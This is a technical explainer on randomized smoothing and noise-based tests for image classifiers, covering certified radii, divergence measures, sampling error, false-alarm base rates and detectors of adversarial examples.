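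Placing a denoiser in front of the network helps but introduces errors. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), diffusion models misestimate the noise, so the cleaned images differ systematically from those the classifier was trained on. This reduces certified accuracy most at larger radii. Retraining the classifier to tolerate the difference gave a certified accuracy of 92.0% on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best competing method.

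### Why faint changes to every pixel are hard to certify

An attacker who may change each of an input's d values by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit) can produce a change with an ℓ2 size of ε√d. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Covering a change of one brightness level, 1/255, in every value takes a radius of 388/255 = 1.52, and the best systems certify about 40% of photographs at 1.5. The change of 0.007 per value that turned Goodfellow and colleagues' panda into a gibbon has an ℓ2 size of about 2.7 at this resolution, and Lei and colleagues certify 25% of photographs at 2.5. A change of eight levels, which people may still overlook, would take a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius would require a σ of 3.2 even if all of 100,000 noisy copies agreed, and that is more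 than three times the range from dark to bright.

Changing the shape of the noise probably can't do much to extend the guarantee, according to work from 2020. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues studied a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each input value. They proved that the largest ℓ∞ radius these distributions can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, so they scale no better than the Gaussian. In *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues showed that protecting every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size ε requires noise whose standard deviation, for 99% of the pixels, grows in proportion to ε√d and eventually overwhelms the image.

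In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues found a similar limit for any method that uses only the vote shares. The limit does not cover methods that use more information. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, for example, also takes votes under a second noise distribution, and proves a larger radius for networks whose correct answers are suitably concentrated.

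Higher resolution doesn't shrink the ℓ∞ radius if the network can tolerate correspondingly more noise. Enlarging a picture sevenfold in each direction makes √d seven times larger, but a network that averages each block of pixels can also tolerate a σ seven times larger, so at best the radius stays the same. Present networks don't tolerate that much noise, since they already lose much of their accuracy on large photographs at σ = 1.0.

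The problem nearly disappears when the input is short. Li certifies traffic classifiers against changes to features that an attacker controls directly, and one dataset has only 14 of these. Covering ε = 0.05 on that dataset requires a radius of 0.05 × √14 = 0.19. On that dataset and another with 25 such features, between 55% and 100% of test cases met the required radius.

### Computing cost and faster certificates

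In tests reported in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 123.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. *LipNeXt* (2026) calls this much computation prohibitive, and argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high where a guarantee must be absolute. It proposes networks whose outputs provably cannot change faster than a set rate, so that a single run can give a certificate with no statistical error. The drawback is lower accuracy. In a comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues at a radius of 0.14, the largest LipNeXt network, with two billion parameters, had a certified accuracy of 41.2%, while a much smaller smoothed network had 56.1% with only 2,000 copies per photograph.

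Some ways of reducing computing time keep the guarantee intact. Lei and colleagues used 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 with one of their networks, which cut the time per photograph from 53 seconds to 6 and lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 2.0 by at most one point. In the Laplace-bridged paper's comparison, Voráček's confidence sequences, which allow early stopping, cut the time from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds with almost no change in accuracy.

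Predicting the vote instead of running it is riskier. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote. The predictions overstated the radius for about a fifth of the test images, by roughly 30% on average, so the method provides no certificate.

**Laplace-bridged smoothing** runs the network once and calculates how its internal features respond to very small changes in the input. It assumes that they respond linearly to the full noise too, and uses this to approximate the distribution of the class scores. It then draws its 100,000 samples from a simple distribution fitted to that approximation, which takes far less computation than running the network. The time per ImageNet photograph falls to 10.8 seconds, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, one CIFAR-10 network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

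The paper's argument that the method preserves the formal guarantee has a gap. The theorem needs a lower bound on the top class's share of the network's real votes, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is a lower bound on that class's share in the fitted distribution. The paper bounds one of the approximation errors, assuming the scores vary little, but the procedure never subtracts any error from pA or the radius.

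The paper's own results suggest that the error can be very large. For ImageNet networks trained without noise, the method gives a certified accuracy of 58.2% at a radius of 0.5, while real sampling at the same σ gives 0.2%. With 100,000 copies, sampling would detect nearly every clear majority, so most of the majorities the method reports probably don't exist. The method's radius is therefore best treated as an unproven estimate.

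Zargarbashi and colleagues propose **proxy certificates**, which openly weaken the guarantee. The proxy uses the network's score for the predicted class on a single noisy copy of the image, and approves the prediction if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester runs the full procedure on a few hundred unlabelled images and measures how often the proxy approves images that the full procedure can't certify. At a radius of 0.14, the proxy needs one run for the certificate and 50 for the label, compared with 2,000 for ordinary smoothing, but certified accuracy is 48.5% instead of 56.1%.

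The guarantee limits the average rate of false approvals, here to 5% over future images and possible calibration sets. The limit holds for the worst small change to each image, but only if the original images resemble those used to set the threshold. Some classes of images can have a higher rate than the average, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses starting images mainly from such a class.

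The proxy also works only at small radii. To keep the rate of false approvals below 5% after an attack of size r, the tester must keep the rate before the attack below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. Demonstrating a rate of 0.08% takes about 1,200 calibration images. These experiments used 200 to 500, and the proxy certified nothing at 0.75. The tester can also run the full procedure whenever the proxy does not approve an image. This recovers the lost coverage at 0.14 but takes an average of 829 runs per image, and the guarantee still holds only on average.

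### Rounding and random numbers

Voráček and Hein's remedy for false certificates caused by rounding relies on digital images having a fixed set of brightness levels. If the program rounds the noise to a fine grid that contains those levels, it can add the image and noise exactly, using integers. The result is the same as adding exact Gaussian noise and then rounding the sum, so the theorem applies in full to a classifier that rounds its input first.

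The proof also assumes independent noise with the stated σ. If a faulty generator produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 and the program puts 0.5 into the formula, every radius is 11% too large. Repeated noise is harder to notice. If ten processors share the work on 100,000 copies but start their random number generators from the same seed, only 10,000 of the copies are different. If they all agree, the program reports a radius of 1.91 at σ = 0.5, but 10,000 different copies support only 1.60. Giving each processor an independent stream of random numbers prevents this.

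An attacker who can predict the noise could search for an image that gives a misleading vote when that noise is added. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore require fresh noise for every query, and the attacker must not know it when choosing how to change the image. A cryptographic random number generator makes the noise hard to predict as long as its seed stays secret.

The random number generator may also be compromised. In *Machine Learning Needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) hid a fault in a generator that made smoothing overstate or understate robustness. NIST's recommended randomness tests did not detect the fault, and the researchers called for stricter tests for machine learning.

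## How is the change in outputs under noise measured?

An ordinary network can rarely be certified under strong noise, but its predictions on noisy copies of an input can still show whether it is behaving normally. The tester needs a baseline to compare those predictions with, a measure of the difference, and some knowledge of how large that difference gets when nothing is wrong.

### Four comparisons

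The simplest test runs the network on the original input and on noisy copies of it, then counts the copies that keep the original label. Li and colleagues use this comparison in training, penalising the network when its scores for a noisy image differ from its scores for the original. For networks that predict a quantity, such as a death rate, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the average squared difference between the noisy and original outputs. The original output is needed because the noisy outputs can agree with each other but differ from it. If 90 of 100 noisy copies get the label "speed limit", the output looks stable, but the network may have labelled the original picture "stop".

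Testers can also compare outputs at different noise levels to find where the answers start to change. They can compare outputs for different inputs to tell whether an input is odd or the network handles noise badly, as with the elephant whose label changed to "cup".

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) made both comparisons on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As the noise grew, the outputs for different photographs became nearly identical and stopped changing from one noise level to the next. At that point the votes depend only on the network, so noise that strong is useless for judging a single input, but the paper also uses it to look for backdoored models.

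Finally, a tester can run a suspect model and a reference model on the same noisy copies. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) compares models in this way, though without added noise. Over the full output distributions, DNA models seemed to agree with each other about as well as text models did. When only the most probable outputs were compared, the DNA models differed more, while the text models hardly changed. It is safest to make choices like which outputs to include before examining the suspect model. The tester also needs more than one reference model, because normal networks trained separately will disagree to some extent, and the tester has to know by how much.

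### Measures of spread and difference

The **top-class share** is the largest of the shares p_c in the noisy output distribution. It ignores how the remaining votes fall, which **Shannon entropy** takes into account:

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

The entropy sum runs over all classes, and a class with no votes adds nothing. Entropy is zero bits when all votes go to one class and log₂ K bits when K classes share them equally. If 100 votes split 55/45 between two classes, the entropy is 0.99 bits. If 55 votes go to one class and the other 45 each go to a different class, the top-class share is still 55% but the entropy is 3.46 bits.

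Some researchers divide entropy by its maximum, log₂ K for a network with K classes, to get a value between 0 and 1. The result therefore depends on the number of classes. An entropy of 1.60 bits becomes 0.80 with four classes and 0.16 with 1,000.

Comparing two noisy output distributions, P with shares p_c and Q with shares q_c, calls for a different kind of measure. The three most common are

Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|

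Kullback-Leibler divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_c log₂(p_c/q_c)

Jensen-Shannon divergence: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Total variation is the share of votes that would have to move to turn one distribution, P, into another, Q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q measures how much evidence a vote drawn from P gives, on average, that it came from P rather than Q. It depends on which distribution comes first, and it is infinite if P has votes in a class where Q has none. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and it always lies between 0 and 1 bit.

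Suppose that a tester collects 100 votes for each of two images, and that the network has four classes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image P | 55 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 1.60 |
| Image Q | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Average, M | 77 | 13 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

The JS divergence is the entropy of the average minus the average of the two entropies, or 1.09 − 0.84 = 0.25 bits. The total variation is 0.44. KL(Q‖P) is 0.79 bits, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite because image Q has no votes in classes 3 and 4. With only 100 copies, the missing votes may just mean that those classes are rare. The genomics paper reports the square root of the JS divergence, here 0.50, because the square root behaves like an ordinary distance.

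Entropy doesn't depend on which class gets the most votes. If image Q's 99 votes had gone to class 2 and its one other vote to class 1, its entropy would still be 0.08 bits, but its JS divergence from image P would double to 0.51.

When the tester compares noisy votes with a single original label, total variation, KL divergence and JS divergence add nothing to p, the share of noisy copies that keep that label. The total variation is 1 − p, and the KL divergence of the original from the noisy votes is −log₂ p. The JS divergence also depends only on p, so the tester may as well report p itself.

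### Why noisy outputs at nearby inputs cannot differ much

The divergence between the noisy outputs for two inputs has an upper limit that holds for every network. It comes from the same two clouds of noisy copies as the certified radius. The logarithm of the ratio between the shifted cloud and the original one at a point z is δ·(z − x)/σ² − d²/(2σ²), where d is the size of the change δ. Over the shifted cloud, δ·(z − x) averages d². The average logarithm, which is the KL divergence between the clouds, is therefore d²/σ² − d²/(2σ²), or

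KL = d²/(2σ²)

The formula uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

By the data-processing inequality, processing the noisy copies cannot increase the divergence between the two clouds, because it can discard information about which cloud a copy came from but cannot add any. The KL divergence between the two inputs' noisy output distributions is therefore at most d²/(2σ²) for any network. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) use the same reasoning in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* to show that the total variation is at most 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1. With σ = 0.5, no class's share can differ by more than 8 percentage points between inputs 0.1 apart, or 38 points between inputs 0.5 apart. At a distance of 2.0 the limit is 95 points, which rules out very little, and a trigger can change an input by much more than 2.0.

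The KL limit alone is enough for a certificate. Suppose two classes split the votes 80 to 20. The winner cannot change before the votes are even, and an even split has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from 80/20. With σ = 0.5, the two clouds don't reach that divergence until d = 0.33, so no smaller change to the input can alter the result. Li and colleagues' formula raises this to 0.34, still below the theorem's 0.42. It uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the general method of deriving certificates from divergences gives a smaller radius than the best possible for most divergences.

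Because of this limit, averaging over noise can hide a brittle spot as well as reveal one. Suppose the network labels 95% of the noisy copies of a photograph "stop", but labels an adversarial example only 0.1 away "speed limit". At σ = 0.5, the network must also label at least 92% of the adversarial example's noisy copies "stop". Comparing the two images' noisy outputs would therefore show almost no difference, but comparing the adversarial example's noisy outputs with its noise-free output would expose it, since fewer than 8% of the copies can keep the label "speed limit". A tester who has only the original photograph can't make that second comparison and sees only the 95% agreement.

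The limit doesn't apply to comparisons between noise levels. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) derives the Rényi divergence between clouds with different σ, which includes terms proportional to the number of input values. For a photograph with 150,528 values, clouds with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.26 around the same image have a KL divergence of about 226 nats. A network could in principle distinguish the two noise levels almost without error and give different outputs at each. A sudden change in the votes between two close noise levels would be odd, but no theorem rules it out.

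### Escape noise and unusual inputs

Instead of relying on a single noise level, a tester can raise σ until the prediction becomes unstable. Ren and colleagues define **escape noise** as the smallest σ at which the network's predicted class gets half of the votes or fewer. They usually add the noise to the network's hidden activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, so their σ values can't be compared with those for noise added to pixels. They ran the network 1,000 times per input at each noise level, or 100 times for ImageNet.

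One example compares two horse photographs from CIFAR-10. The network still labelled the typical horse "horse" in most runs with noise at σ = 0.2, but its predictions for the unusual horse shifted to "bird" or "airplane" under much weaker noise.

To see whether this holds generally, Ren and colleagues compared escape noise with two existing measures of how typical an image is. The memorisation score is the chance that a network labels an image correctly after training on it, minus the chance when that image is left out of the training set. A high score means that networks usually get the image right only if they have trained on it. The consistency score measures how often networks correctly label an image they haven't trained on. Computing either score takes many trained networks, while escape noise needs only one.

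On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, images with high consistency scores and low memorisation scores had high escape noise, while irregular images had much lower escape noise. Ren and colleagues call the correlation strong. Their plots average over images with similar scores, which makes the trend easy to see but hides how far individual images depart from it. Adding noise to the input gave a similar trend, so the finding is also relevant to ordinary smoothing. Escape noise also differs from the network's confidence. During training on CIFAR-10, the average top score kept rising while escape noise stayed about the same.

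Where the noise was added mattered more in another experiment. Ren and colleagues trained networks on data in which a growing share of the images had random labels. As that share rose, average escape noise fell steadily when they added the noise to the activations, but showed no consistent pattern when they added it to the input or the network's weights.

Escape noise depends on the shape of the class boundary as well as the distance to its nearest point. In Cohen and colleagues' example with a single number as input, the network outputs "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" elsewhere. At x = 0, "no" falls to half of the votes at σ = 0.90. If the network instead output "no" for everything below 0.61, the nearest boundary would still be 0.61 away, but "no" would keep more than half of the votes at any σ, so the escape noise would be infinite.

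A photograph of an animal in an odd pose or of a rare breed can have low escape noise even if nobody has altered it. Low escape noise is better evidence that the prediction may be wrong than that someone has tampered with the image. When Cohen and colleagues classified ordinary ImageNet photographs using 100 noisy copies of each, the smoothed classifier was wrong on most of the photographs where the vote was too close to determine a winner.

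### Choosing the noise level

The noise must be strong enough to change the labels of some inputs, but weak enough that the votes still depend on the input. The useful range varies with the data and the network, including how the network was trained. *RRISE* uses σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.10 for CIFAR-100, presumably because noise more easily obscures the finer distinctions between its classes. Cohen and colleagues found that a smoothed classifier had lower certified accuracy if it was trained at a different noise level from the one it was later used with, and that training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

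Levene and Harris suggest plotting the network's error against σ on data with known answers. They raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, measuring it as a multiple of each input value's standard deviation. At each step, they found the error that the network stayed below in 95% of noise draws. The curves tend to start flat, rise steeply and then level off, and the knee where the steep part begins is one candidate for σ.

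The knee is not always a sensible choice of σ. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with noise on every pixel, the knee was at σ = 0.19, where the error was 2.8 times its value without noise. For a network that predicts cancer death rates, the error at the knee was almost 18 times its value without noise. For a breast-cancer classifier with noise on every feature, the fitted knee was at zero, so the curve had no flat part. Another option is the σ at which the error doubles, which Levene and Harris prefer for the death-rate network. This σ was 0.15 for the digit network and 0.05 for the death-rate network.

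The stage at which the program adds noise can change the result as much as the choice of σ. Many networks first rescale the pixel values, for instance by dividing them by 0.25. Noise of σ = 0.25 added after that step is equivalent to σ = 0.06 on the original pixels. Programs also often clip noisy values to the range from 0 to 1. A black pixel cannot get darker, so clipping removes half of its noise, and at σ = 0.25 its average value rises from 0 to 0.10. Dark pictures therefore turn slightly grey and receive less noise than mid-toned ones. These effects do not invalidate a test as long as the tester treats ordinary and suspect inputs in the same way.

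### Sampling error

A sample of 100 noisy copies is enough to separate images P and Q above, but it gives only a rough estimate of either distribution. If the true top-class share is 55%, that class will usually get between 45 and 65 votes. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, to about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 copies and 1 point with 10,000. Rare outcomes are easy to miss. If the network gives a strange answer to one noisy copy in 100, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

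Small samples also make entropy estimates too low on average, because rare classes often receive no votes. For the 55/25/15/5 distribution, ten copies give an average of 1.36 bits instead of 1.60. Divergence estimates are too high, because two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. Two sets of 100 votes from that distribution have an average JS divergence of about 0.01 bits, and two sets of 20 about 0.05 bits. A tester who uses 20 copies for a suspect input and 1,000 for the ordinary ones could mistake the resulting bias for a difference between the inputs.

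A permutation test shows how much divergence chance alone would produce. The tester pools the 200 votes for images P and Q, shuffles them, splits them into two sets of 100 and calculates the divergence between the sets. Repeating this many times gives the range of divergences to expect if both images had the same vote distribution. For P and Q, only about one split in a thousand would produce a JS divergence above 0.06 bits, so chance can't explain the observed 0.25. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark for the randomness of language models' outputs, uses random splits to correct a different distance. It calculates the distance for each of 999 splits, subtracts the average of these from the observed distance and divides the result by their standard deviation.

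Using more noisy copies gives a better estimate for one image, but it doesn't reduce the differences between ordinary images. With a million votes each, the typical horse and the unusual horse would still have different vote distributions, and the difference would be highly significant in a permutation test. Whether that difference is abnormal depends on how much ordinary images differ from one another.

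### Setting a threshold

Testers usually set the threshold for flagging an input by running the test on clean inputs and recording the scores. To get a false positive rate of 1%, the tester sets the threshold so that 1% of the clean scores lie beyond it. If both unusually scattered and unusually steady votes are suspicious, the tester needs two thresholds and divides the 1% between them. The same method works for whole models if the tester has enough clean models to score, and conformal calibration can turn the target false positive rate into a guarantee.

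A threshold set from only a few clean inputs is unreliable. Suppose a tester scores 100 clean images and places the threshold at the most extreme score. The false positive rate on future images will average about 1%, but there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%. Very low rates take a lot of data to confirm. Even if none of 30,000 clean inputs raises an alarm, the tester can only be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below one in 10,000.

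The clean inputs also have to resemble those the network will receive in use, including the rare ones. A threshold set on images of typical horses will flag most images of unusual ones. Some classes are less stable than others, so a single threshold can produce most of its false alarms in a few classes. If a tester tries ten noise levels, each with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, and raises an alarm when any result crosses its threshold, the overall false positive rate may be nearly 10%. Combining the ten results into one score before setting the threshold fixes this.

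### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare enough. Suppose that a test has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that one input in 10,000 is anomalous. Out of a million inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 anomalous inputs | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 normal inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The test raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about 1%. People tend to expect a share closer to 99% because they look at the test's error rate and forget how rare anomalies are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this point about software that detects computer break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance. In the example, catching all 100 anomalies instead of 99 would leave the share of real alarms at about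 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Detectors in computer security seldom come close to that false positive rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put the rate for most machine-learning detectors at around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, though they still preferred false alarms to missed attacks as long as analysts could sort through them. That preference may be reasonable for a few dozen alarms a day, but not for a network that labels millions of images.

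A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the example, a second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged inputs, would leave 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. Repeating the noise test with fresh noise wouldn't do this, because it would flag mostly the same normal images again. The unusual horse, for example, loses its label under weak noise every time.

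## Does noise expose adversarial examples?

Noise exposes most adversarial examples whose makers took no account of the test. Nobody has shown that it reliably exposes the others.

### Why noise might undo an attack

An attacker tailors each adversarial change to a single image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed that such changes overfit to the image, so random noise partly undoes them and moves the network's scores back towards the correct class. A clean image has no other class to return to, so noise should move its scores in no particular direction. (Triggered inputs often show the opposite sign, an unusually stable output.)

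Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The distance from an adversarial image to its original was typically about 8% of the distance to any other image in the dataset. When they moved away from the adversarial image in random directions, they mostly found the original class, so the wrong class occupied a narrow cone. Adversarial images were also farther from the nearest class boundary than clean ones, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This ruled out the simpler explanation that adversarial images are unstable because they lie just across a boundary.

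Counting labels would still miss many of these attacks. As the noise grew, the probability of the correct class rose faster than that of any other class, but on average it never became the highest. Roth and colleagues therefore measured changes in the scores rather than relying on a change of label.

### The log-odds test

The test uses logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Let y be the class the network assigns to an input x, and let s_z(x) be the logit of some other class z. The log-odds of z against y are

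L_z(x) = s_z(x) − s_y(x)

The log-odds L_z(x) of another class z against the predicted class y are negative, because y has the highest score. The tester adds noise to the input x many times and averages the change in the log-odds, L_z(x + noise) − L_z(x). A large average rise means that noise is moving the network's output from y towards z.

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the tester also needs to know what change is normal for each pair. Let m be the mean change for clean training images of class y, and d its standard deviation. The test statistic is

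G_z(x) = (average change − m) / d

Suppose a network labels a picture "dog", and noise raises the log-odds of both "cat" and "horse" by 2.5. On clean pictures of dogs, noise changes the log-odds of "cat" by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so G is 3.5 and the rise is suspicious. It changes the log-odds of "horse" by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so G is 1.0 and the rise is ordinary.

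The tester sets a separate threshold for each pair of classes, using clean images to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level such as 1%. The test flags the input if G_z exceeds its threshold for any z. It can also suggest a corrected label, which is the class z whose G_z exceeds its threshold by the most. If both thresholds in the example are 2.0, the test flags the picture and changes its label to "cat".

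Roth and colleagues tested this against a standard attack that refines its changes to an image over 20 steps, altering each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. With their best CIFAR-10 network, they detected 99.1% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. With two smaller networks, they detected 95.0% and 93.8%, with false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. With five ImageNet networks, they detected 99.6% to 99.9%, with false positive rates of 0.3% to 1.9%.

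The attack cut the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.6%. Correction raised it to 92.7%, using a more elaborate version of the method that trains another classifier on the test statistics of attacked images.

These results were striking for 2019, but the attacker didn't know about the test. When Roth and colleagues tried an attacker who did, the best network's detection rate fell to 71.4% and its false positive rate rose to 4.5%. Adaptive attackers later defeated tests of this kind.

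### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an adversarial example, not classify it correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this makes detection easier by only a factor of two in distance if computing time is ignored, because a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be converted into a classifier robust to perturbations half that size.

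A classifier that can also reject inputs counts as robust at distance ε for a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either labels it correctly or rejects it. One that rejects everything doesn't qualify, because it must accept x itself.

Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on a possibly altered image x′ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.

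This works because every image the search can reach is within ε of the clean image x. The attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′, and the search moves at most another ε/2 from x′. Every image within ε of x that the detector accepts has the correct label, so whatever the search finds is correct. The search must find something, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it.

Error-correcting codes obey the same rule: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

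The converse builds a detector that is robust at ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects x′ if the classifier gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of x′. The images x and x′ are at most ε apart, so their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust at x, so it gives the midpoint the correct label. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier gives x′ the same label as the midpoint, so the label of x′ is also correct.

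Both constructions need a search through a ball of possible images, which is infeasible for a large network. Tramèr argues that a claim about a detector still implies a claim about a classifier built from the same training data, and that researchers know much more about how well classifiers can perform.

He applied this to 14 published detectors. Most papers gave only error rates, so he estimated the share of images a detector handles robustly by subtracting from 100% the ordinary classification error, the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed. For 12 of the 14, the result implied a classifier far better than any then known. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed figure was 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known had 30%. Another paper claimed success on handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9, much more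 than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of a different class.

The log-odds test is one of the two exceptions only because of the figures Tramèr used. He credits it with at least 66% at 8/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255. The 66% matches what Roth and colleagues measured for their seven-layer network against the attacker who knew about the test. The same calculation gives about 95% with their headline figures for the best network, which would have put the test with the other 12.

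The reduction does not prove any of these detectors wrong. The claims could be true, since a slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing time. Robust training already reaches 100% on the CIFAR-10 images used for training and falls short only on new ones. More likely, most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they held for all attacks.

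His definition of robustness is also lenient towards detectors. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out that a detector may reject an image after even the tiniest change without this counting as an error. Such a detector would be useless to someone whose camera adds a little noise. The paper proposes penalising each rejection according to the size of the change.

The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual way of measuring a patch, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't have this property. The reduction therefore doesn't apply directly to detectors of stickers and similar patches.

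### Rejecting what cannot be certified

The converse construction, which builds a detector from a classifier, becomes practical when the classifier provides certificates, because a certificate replaces the impossible search. The detector accepts an input if it can certify the classifier's prediction at that radius and rejects the input otherwise.

For a smoothed classifier, this means requiring a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a clean photograph meets this requirement and is labelled correctly. By the midpoint argument, an attacker who moves it by less than 2r, twice the distance the certificate covers, can get it rejected but cannot get a wrong label accepted.

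However, it also rejects many clean photographs. The table shows how many, calculated from the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, who chose the best noise level for each radius.

| Required radius, r | Distance covered, 2r | Noise level, σ | Correct with no rejection | Correct and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
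| 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

To cover changes of up to 1.0, the detector loses correct answers on 18% of clean photographs. It still does better than the same method without rejection, which has a certified accuracy of 37% at a radius of 1.0.

Better base classifiers have reduced the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. With the diffusion-model denoiser that Sun and colleagues ran at σ = 0.5, requiring a radius of 0.5 lowers accuracy by ten points instead of 18. On handwritten digits, the retrained classifier from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* would let a detector cover changes of up to 2.5 while answering 92% of clean digits correctly. A detector built on a network that never trained on noise would reject almost everything.

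Choosing noise to suit the threat can also help. One of Li's smoothed network-traffic classifiers abstained on 68% of the samples in one dataset when every feature received equal noise. It abstained on 8% when the noise was designed around the features an attacker can control directly, but the guarantee then covers changes to those features only. On a third dataset, the smoothed classifier was right only 30% to 42% of the time, and reducing abstentions could not fix that.

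*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier that can abstain faces a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, no matter which algorithm selects the inputs to reject.

Because smoothing uses random noise, an altered image that should fail a test at 99.9% confidence has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. An attacker who can submit it 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, has up to a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. The operator therefore has to limit repeated attempts or require much higher confidence.

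A classifier can also reject inputs without using noise. *Playing it Safe* (2019) starts from a classifier trained to resist attacks and abstains near its class boundaries, because it assumes that most adversarial examples barely cross one. It checks whether an input is near a boundary by attacking it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the input is far from one. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) provides that proof by limiting how fast the network's scores can change and adding an extra output for inputs too close to a boundary. Its networks reached a certified accuracy of 63% on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58.

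### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not changed the conclusion about noise tests, although it suggests that evading one can have drawbacks for the attacker. Researchers still find that adversarial examples are fragile. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slid a mask across CIFAR-10 images instead of adding noise. They tested nine standard attacks and found that the network's confidence fluctuated more for adversarial images than for the originals.

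In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) added Gaussian noise to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. They compared the network's output before and after adding noise, took the median of eight attempts and flagged changes of more than two standard deviations. On average, they detected 94.8% of attacked images with a false positive rate of 3.0%.

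The attacks were easy to detect because most stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which leaves the image close to the class boundary, where a little noise can push it back. The average also excludes failed attacks and images that the network had already misclassified. When the researchers counted failed attacks for one chest X-ray network, the detection rate was 86.1%. They didn't try an adaptive attack, though they conclude that nobody can craft one against the method.

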